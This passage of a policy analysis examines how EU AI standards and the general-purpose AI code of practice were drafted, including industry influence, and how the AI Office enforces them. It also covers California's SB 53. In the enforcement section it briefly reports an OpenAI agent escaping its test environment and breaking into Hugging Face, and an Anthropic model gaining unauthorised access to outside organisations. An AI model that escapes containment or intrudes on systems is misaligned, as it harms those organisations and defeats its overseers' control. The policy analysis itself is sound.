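| Formal objection | A member state or the Parliament | Ask the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation |

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It covers ten topics, from risk management and datasets to human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission asked for objectively verifiable criteria and test methods where applicable, and ruled out international standards that do not fit the AI Act's purpose. CEN and CENELEC must report on how they have helped small companies and social groups take part. They were free to refuse the work but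 accepted the original request in 2023.

Once drafting begins, the European Commission can watch and advise. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the act's implementation. The observers attend meetings, explain what the act requires and point out problems early, but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure of the standards and how they fitted together.

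The final assessment has more force because the Commission can withhold the citation. Its checklist covers whether a text leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether other people could reproduce the tests, and whether the requirements concern the product or merely the company's competence and resources. The Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess drafts of earlier standards, but has confirmed that the firm, which also has people in JTC 21, will not assess the AI standards. The AI Office will assess them with help from the Commission's own research centre.

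The Commission says it can judge whether a draft standard satisfies the law but cannot interfere with its technical substance. Legal and technical questions are hard to separate for AI. Whether a bias test adequately protects people from discrimination is a legal question, but the answer may depend on the test's sample size and error threshold.

When a standard is cited in the Official Journal, the burden of proof shifts. If a product follows the cited standard, a public authority must show that the product breaks the law, according to the European Commission's guidance on the AI standards. A weak standard would therefore make enforcement harder, as well as giving companies poor advice.

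Common specifications let the Commission write the technical detail itself. Article 41 of the act allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or neglects fundamental rights, provided that no suitable harmonised standard is available or expected soon. A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore avoid accepting a weak standard, but only if it has the staff and the will to write a better one. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that despite the delays it had no current plans to use the power. It said it preferred to support JTC 21, could fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

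### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whose involvement was clear from other members' posts, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society.

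More than half of the 54 corporate members were European, and nearly a quarter, about a dozen people, worked for American companies. Civil society had roughly as many members as the American companies did. These totals alone do not show American dominance, but Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, while most European companies had one.

The search also missed over a quarter of the members, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every name, but saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. That seems too confident, because consultants advertise committee work to attract clients, and civil servants and union officials have less reason to mention it.

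A questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025 produced a different result. By the Commission's account, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the results are on a platform that the public cannot access, the Commission gave no response rate, and "independents" may include consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with industry. A year before giving this account, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority, and had called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

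Companies and their consultants probably held about half the seats, and perhaps more. Corporations alone made up more than a third of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. ANSI usually limits any one interest to a third in a safety standard, although it would count the makers and users of AI separately.

Votes belong to the national standards bodies and matter more than seats on the committee. A multinational can join several of these bodies through its local offices by paying each membership fee. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts defending comments made by colleagues from their own company who sat in another country's delegation. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar views and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations.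 A delegation head must present the national committee's agreed position, but may have considerable influence over it.

Much of this testimony is anonymous and comes from critics of the process, but membership figures from the few national bodies that publish them broadly support it. Civil society supplied 4% of France's AI committee and two of the 89 members of Britain's, which still takes part in European standardisation. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee. These figures show how few people were in a position to oppose companies, but they do not prove that companies coordinated their votes.

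Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, gives consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses a right to representation. Four organisations fill these roles and receive EU funding, but none has a vote:

- **Small Business Standards (SBS)** leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- **ANEC**, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.
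- **The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)** leads the task group on inclusiveness.
- **The Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS)** mainly monitors the work.

SBS has more influence than its lack of a vote suggests, because the leader of a working group helps decide when the experts have reached consensus. Funding is a greater limit for the others. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million to cover all their standards work, including AI. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering comments and attending meetings was a full-time job. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, and one from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation system, published in June 2025, also found that cost, long procedures and a shortage of skills hindered these organisations.

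The Commission has tried to help by funding experts from universities, small companies and social groups, and by urging national authorities to take part. It also points out that JTC 21 has more consumer, worker and human rights experts than other work on product safety. That is a fair comparison with past practice, but a committee on toy safety, for example, has less need for experts in discrimination law.

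### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

A disagreement over one international standard is better evidence of who prevails than a count of committee seats. ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in 2023, specifies a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The same Microsoft employee edited the text at SC 42 and the corresponding work at JTC 21.

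The objection concerned the meaning of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment system wrongly rejected some disabled applicants at almost no cost to its provider, a provider that considered only its own risks could give the problem a low priority. The AI Act would require it to consider the harm to the applicants. The same expert feared that the international definition of risk would have allowed companies to balance human rights against profit.

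The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. JTC 21 then worked through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the act and writing new material where it did not. The argument delayed the start of work on the new standard by more than a year.

This was public influence on a private standard, and it raised the level of protection. The Commission had clear authority, because it decides which standards to cite, and it gave its reasons openly. The evidence for where the original push came from is weak, because it rests on an anonymous account. Like the officials, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, thought the text was a poor fit, because it covers organisations and their processes while the act regulates products.

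International standards still shape the European ones. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO and IEC standards. Of the seven editors of those international standards whom Corporate Europe Observatory could identify, six worked for companies. ETUC and the other funded organisations have no automatic right to take part at the international level, so they may not see a text until companies have set its structure. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this kind of agenda-setting.

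### Missed deadlines and a small drafting group

The standards were originally due in April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for national officials. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays, and the Commission replaced its request in June 2025.

Official documents give different dates for the new deadline. Article 1 of the Commission's June 2025 decision sets it at 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision's date. The secretariat's September 2025 slides put it at August 2026. The decision is the legal text, but nobody seems to have worked to its deadline. By September the secretariat expected the first mature drafts to reach public consultation at the end of 2025, and the first finished standards in the second half of 2026. The request expires on 28 February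 2027.

The secretariat blamed the delay on the novelty and complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing the European work because they preferred international standards. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a disagreement about content slowed the work, but not that anyone prolonged the disagreement to cause delay.

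In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee committees such as JTC 21, adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

1. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.
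2. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the separate formal vote that normally follows. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Their plan kept the public enquiry but made it much less useful to critics. For example, ANEC might find that a draft allowed companies to test a system only on the groups for which it worked well. If the national bodies approved the draft anyway, the flaw could remain in the first edition, and the Commission might cite that edition before JTC 21 finished the next one.

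CEN and CENELEC said they had acted in consultation with institutional partners and the four funded organisations, but this does not mean that those bodies agreed. Their statement does not identify supporters, objectors or the members of the drafting group.

Speed is the better explanation for the decision. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, the drafts were late, and the Commission had urged the two bodies to act. No public evidence shows that a company asked for the small group, but a change made for speed can still increase corporate influence. Choosing from experts who were already active favoured people whose employers could pay them to attend, and reducing the working groups' role gave ETUC and ANEC fewer opportunities to object. If the drafting group's members and the changes they made were public, outsiders could check whether corporate influence had increased.

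### One cited standard and a later start for the law

EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems that JTC 21 wrote after the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, was the first to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and that ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning. The catalogue entry for iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June, so the standard does not appear to have taken the shortcut. It was probably not one of the six delayed drafts either, since it was almost ready for public enquiry when the boards announced their measures.

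The standard had been published by the end of July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first in support of the act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the other main standards, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, by the end of 2026. The Commission would still have to assess each of these before it could carry a presumption of conformity.

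EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its compliance work throughout a system's life. Good procedures may prevent harm, but they do not guarantee a fair result. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could follow every prescribed step for finding and reducing bias and still sell a system that discriminates. Hallensleben similarly argued that enforcement is harder when a standard prescribes a process but not an outcome.

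The late standards gave legislators a reason to postpone the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules apply only after the supporting standards or common specifications became available, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. For the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest.

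The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was signed on 8 July 2026 and changed the timetable as follows:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

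EU legislators gave late standards as one reason for the change. They also cited delays in setting up national authorities and the rising cost of compliance in recital 40. The Commission must now ensure that supporting measures are ready in time.

Fixed dates protect against capture better than the Commission's proposal, which would have tied the start of the law to the standards. Companies that wanted more time could then have tried to get it by prolonging arguments in JTC 21, at least until the proposal's final date. Under the adopted text, another late standard does not automatically move the deadline. But everyone involved has also seen that late standards can help persuade legislators to postpone a law.

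The postponement has a lasting effect on some systems. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it may generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years. The Parliament and the Council clearly had the authority to make this choice, and they used the ordinary legislative procedure. But the change reduced protection for the people these systems assess, at least for a time.

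The omnibus did not amend Regulation 1025/2012, which governs the relationship between the Commission and the standards bodies. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) had called for a broader reform. It proposed an official check that new laws do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies, and a right for the Commission to insist that the European organisations draft a standard themselves. That right would limit the adoption of texts from ISO and IEC. In its 2025 evaluation, the Commission acknowledged some of the problems that consumer groups and unions face, but the evaluation did not change the rules.

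### Part of EU law, written in private

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as purely private documents. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began with a dispute between an Irish builder and a supplier of stone that had damaged a building. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for the stone. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and given it legal effect.

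The ruling left the standard voluntary but made the Commission answerable for more than the final citation. When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry into the AI standards, she relied on the Court's statement that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". The Commission accepts that duty and says it fulfils it through its observers, its reviews of the drafts and the standards bodies' regular reports.

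Public.Resource.Org, the American non-profit that had posted incorporated standards online, and the Irish organisation Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In its 2024 judgment in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, the Court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. The judgment gives the public a strong claim to see an AI standard such as EN 18286 without buying it.

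Neither judgment settled whether the public may see how experts wrote a standard. Corporate Europe Observatory took that issue to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of participating consultants, and the minutes and working documents of JTC 21. It also asked for rules on balance like those that govern the Commission's own expert groups.

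The Commission replied that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not require access to drafts or minutes. It added that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It said it did not have the experts' affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It rejected the rules for expert groups because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of technical knowledge.

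That last argument applies to only part of the complaint. A ban on conflicts of interest would remove people the committee needs, but a public list of employers and clients would exclude nobody and would let readers see whether seven supporters of an amendment represented seven interests or one. The legal argument about drafts is stronger, though still untested. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on access to minutes and lists of participants.

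The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, its review of finished standards was meaningful, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to press CEN and CENELEC for more transparency, and made several suggestions, which the Commission is not obliged to follow.

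The decision weakens the claim that the Commission has simply handed its authority to industry, but it does little for someone who wants to contest a particular standard. Member states and the Parliament can object formally after citation, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. ETUC, ANEC and individual citizens cannot. They can comment during the public enquiry, but under the October 2025 measures their comments may have to wait for the next edition. A rejected job applicant could sue, and a national court could ask the Court of Justice what the standard means, as the Irish court did in *James Elliott*. By then the recruitment system would already have been in use, and its provider could cite the standard as evidence that it had complied with the law.

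## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, before any harmonised standard existed to give them detail, so the EU relied on a code of practice instead. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, thirteen outside experts wrote the text, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on it.

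Participants had no vote, so a company could gain nothing by packing a meeting, as the steel group did at NFPA, or by joining several national delegations, as multinationals do at JTC 21. It could still try to persuade the thirteen experts or threaten not to sign the code.

### What Article 56 provides

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice on model providers' obligations. Under Article 53, every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk from the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause harm on a large scale.

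The article gives participants unequal roles. The AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other interested parties may "support the process". The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether the finished code covers the obligations. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself. The Commission may also give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, but so far it has left this one voluntary.

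The code is less private than a committee standard. Its authors were not officials, but the Commission appointed them, ran their meetings and helped decide whether to accept their text. At JTC 21, by contrast, Commission officials only observe and advise until the experts have finished drafting.

The experts, who chaired the working groups, started work in September 2024. They produced drafts in November, December and the following March, and missed the act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, and the Commission formally confirmed it as a compliance tool on 1 August, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI Board also found it adequate.

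The July text has three chapters. The transparency chapter has a form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter has five measures, including one to respect website owners' reservations of rights when collecting training data (European Parliamentary Research Service [EPRS], 2025). The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and calls for their providers to write and follow a safety framework.

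### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025, before the code was final, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the latter based in Germany, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into how the experts had consulted people. It drew on interviews with participants and on leaked lobbying papers. More than 1,000 parties had expressed interest in taking part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. A little over thirty model providers also received invitations to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of these providers were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

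The other 350 or so organisations took part in working groups and crowded plenary meetings. They submitted questions through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, although they could send written comments on the drafts. Several sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office never circulated minutes of the provider workshops, despite committing to do so.

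Timing made the difference larger. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot on a document before they had seen it. Providers could raise objections to the second draft with the people rewriting it, while civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, recalled hearing at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

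The investigation also covered the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had a contract with Microsoft to promote its AI assistant among French companies, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers. The third contractor was CEPS, a think tank whose paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties in June 2025.

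Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The contractors mostly organised meetings and communications, but according to insiders they also summarised written comments for the drafting. That task needed more independence than the organising did, because a summary can make an objection look marginal or widely shared.

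Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". He said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to providers, unless he meant that everyone could also use the general meetings and written consultations. Neither the investigation nor Kroet's article includes a reply from the chairs.

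A better defence of providers' direct access is that Article 56 gives them a more direct role than civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement may have been a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return. Providers also know things about their models that the chairs needed to learn. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

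These arguments justify holding the workshops but not keeping the minutes private. The AI Office could have published the minutes with trade secrets removed. If providers explained at a workshop why a test would not work, an outside researcher could then have checked their explanation.

### Discrimination in the second and third drafts

The most instructive change concerns discrimination. The second draft required providers to identify and reduce systemic risks, which included large-scale, illegal discrimination, but made a second group, "additional risks for consideration", optional. For example, if banks across Europe built their loan software on one model that rated people with foreign names as worse risks, the model's provider would have had to look for the problem and address it.

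Google and Microsoft each sent member states a confidential paper asking, in identical words, for discrimination to become an optional risk. Both companies argued more generally that the code went beyond the AI Act and would undermine or stifle innovation. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes neither company giving a reason specific to discrimination.

The third draft made the change and softened two copyright provisions that the companies had opposed, arguing that they reversed the burden of proof. The table uses the wording quoted in the investigation.

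| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | On the list of "systemic risks" | Among "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Training data obtained from others | "copyright due diligence" | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Infringement by the model | No "copyright infringing uses of the model" | "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of infringing output |

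The third draft still required a provider to check for discrimination if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

The phrase about high-impact capabilities comes from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which gives the change a possible legal justification. An old, weak model can discriminate as badly as a new, powerful one, so the chairs could have concluded that discrimination was not specific to powerful models. But the same definition includes harm to fundamental rights among the effects that can make a risk systemic. In March 2025, a group of MEPs protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they accused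 the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that Parliament and the member states had agreed.

The leaked papers show that two large competitors wanted this change, and the identical wording shows that they worked from a common text, which they may have written together or taken from a trade association. The next draft included the change. That sequence is consistent with influence, but the chairs could have reached the same view from the act's definition, or because other participants had asked for the same thing. The papers were addressed to member states, and nobody has shown which arguments reached the chairs or persuaded them.

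Looking only at requests that succeeded also exaggerates influence. A fairer test would compare how often the chairs adopted changes that only companies wanted with how often they adopted changes that only civil society wanted. It would require all the written comments, the minutes of the provider workshops and the chairs' reasons for each revision. Even then, a high success rate for companies might mean they had the better technical arguments.

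The inference is stronger for copyright than for discrimination. An anonymous participant from a non-profit said that companies had resisted the copyright measures far harder than those on outside evaluation or risk reduction. The third draft softened several of the copyright measures. Companies also had unusual bargaining power, because a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been useless. Meta had said it would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign" without conceding everything.

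The US government also pressed for a weaker code. In late April 2025 the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the American mission to the EU opposing the text. The letter arrived after the third draft, so it cannot have caused the changes in that draft, although Vice President JD Vance had already attacked European AI regulation in a February speech. A foreign government's objection is public pressure, but this one supported what the largest American companies were asking for.

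The July text still left discrimination off the short list of risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess. The list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the text gives non-discrimination as an example. This is stricter than the optional treatment that Google and Microsoft had requested, but providers have more room to decide that their models pose no such risk than if discrimination were on the list.

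In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Virkkunen describes the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She was encouraging companies to sign, so some flattery is understandable. Her description still fits poorly with Regnier's denial, because the companies whose needs mattered most for getting signatures had their own workshops.

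Carpenter and Moss define capture as a shift away from the public interest caused by an industry's intent and action. The industry's intent and action on the code are well documented, but it is less certain that they caused such a shift. Although the drafts became weaker on discrimination and copyright, a stricter code with few signatures might have protected people less than the final code.

### What a signature gives a company

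A signatory can use the code to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission then focuses on whether the company is following the code, according to its *General FAQ*. The company does not have to design its own method of compliance and persuade the regulator that the method is adequate. Bertuzzi also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Signing the code does not exempt a company from the AI Act or guarantee that the Commission will find it compliant. The code also does not carry the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A company that opts out of a chapter loses that chapter's benefits. Companies that do not sign at all must still meet the same legal obligations by other means.

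Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. No Chinese company was on that first list, according to TechInformed. The number of full signatories fell from 28 in April 2026 to 21 in September, as eight small organisations dropped off the list and one joined, but no large developer left.

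Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the code of overreach. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

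Meta's refusal to sign the code counts against the strongest version of the complaint that providers had privileged access, because Meta attended the provider workshops, lobbied hard and still disliked the outcome. But companies wanted different things, so Meta's dissatisfaction does not show that the others gained little.

Signatories still influence how the code is interpreted. Most have joined a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office and meant to promote consistent application of the text, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Its members are companies that have signed the code. The experts' text often leaves judgements to providers, so an agreed interpretation could matter as much as a change of wording. If the taskforce settled on a narrow reading of "reasonable efforts", for instance, authors would be affected without having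 taken part in the discussion.

The Commission has also developed its own interpretations of the code. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside model evaluators should be. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the report, a provider must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report compares these with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. Such interpretations give the public sector influence over the code after the drafting has ended, and they probably make it more demanding, because a vague duty is easier to satisfy than a detailed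 one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could ask providers to cooperate but could not punish them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how providers must give access to their models and how they can defend themselves in proceedings that may lead to a fine.

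The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said these companies had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal requests.

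The requests suggest that the code has become a benchmark even for companies that did not sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects a provider to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The law requires non-signatories to comply with the act, not with the code's chapters. If the AI Office in practice judges every provider by the chapters, Meta will have to meet a standard it rejected, and non-signatories will also benefit from the compromises that companies won during the drafting.

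The hardest cases so far concern two signatories. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

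Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If they are right, the code probably cannot make up for the exemption. A company that breaks a promise in the code loses its easy proof of compliance, but the Commission can fine it only for breaching the act.

The requests are nonetheless evidence against the idea that companies are treated more leniently for signing. Both companies had signed the whole code, and the AI Office did not accept their first answers. However, everything reported by late November was still a request for information, which does not penalize a company for failing to follow the code.

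People outside the industry have limited ways to challenge providers or the code itself. The AI Office runs a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for businesses that build products on another company's model. The public tool covers AI systems the office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. A loan applicant whose bank used another firm's software would have to complain to a national authority first. None of these tools lets a complainant reopen the wording of the code, and Article 56 provides no formal objection procedure like the one member states can use against a harmonised standard.

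The AI Office also has to decide how many of companies' claims to check. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other organisations warned that the act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, raise a similar concern about provider discretion, although they credit the code with far more extensive measures against misuse than the act contains. Those measures will constrain a developer only if outsiders can check whether it has carried them out.

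## State laws that bind AI companies to their own safety frameworks

Outside experts wrote the European code of practice, and companies decided whether to sign it. California, New York and Illinois let the largest AI developers write their own safety frameworks and make those frameworks legally binding. The laws don't limit how much risk a developer may take, but the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework.

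### From promise to duty in California

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a safety framework. It defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. For instance, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might need stronger protection against theft. Anthropic also promised to appoint an officer responsible for the policy and to update it regularly.

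Since January 2026, SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required only large frontier developers to have a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original training run and 3 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning would be a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if its group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

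The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A recruitment model that unlawfully rejected thousands of disabled applicants would fall outside the definition, although the EU's AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk.

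The act requires the framework to cover ten topics. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when a model crosses them, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Other topics include outside assessments, protecting model weights from theft, responding to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will bypass the company's oversight.

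The first item on the list is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This requirement gives private standards much less force than incorporation by reference or the European presumption of conformity. A developer could probably comply by writing that it reviews ISO's standards each year and adopts whatever it finds useful. But it has to put its approach in writing, so a critic could compare it with the standards.

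When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. The developer also sends confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

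A developer can change its framework at any time without the state's approval. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the act sets no standard for what counts as a good reason.

If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's rules for general-purpose models set a ceiling of 3%, which would be $15 million for the same company. The same $1 million penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Outsiders would struggle to detect many violations, so the act also bars companies from retaliating against risk staff who report them.

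### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois copied most of California's design, including the thresholds for coverage and the definition of catastrophic risk.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
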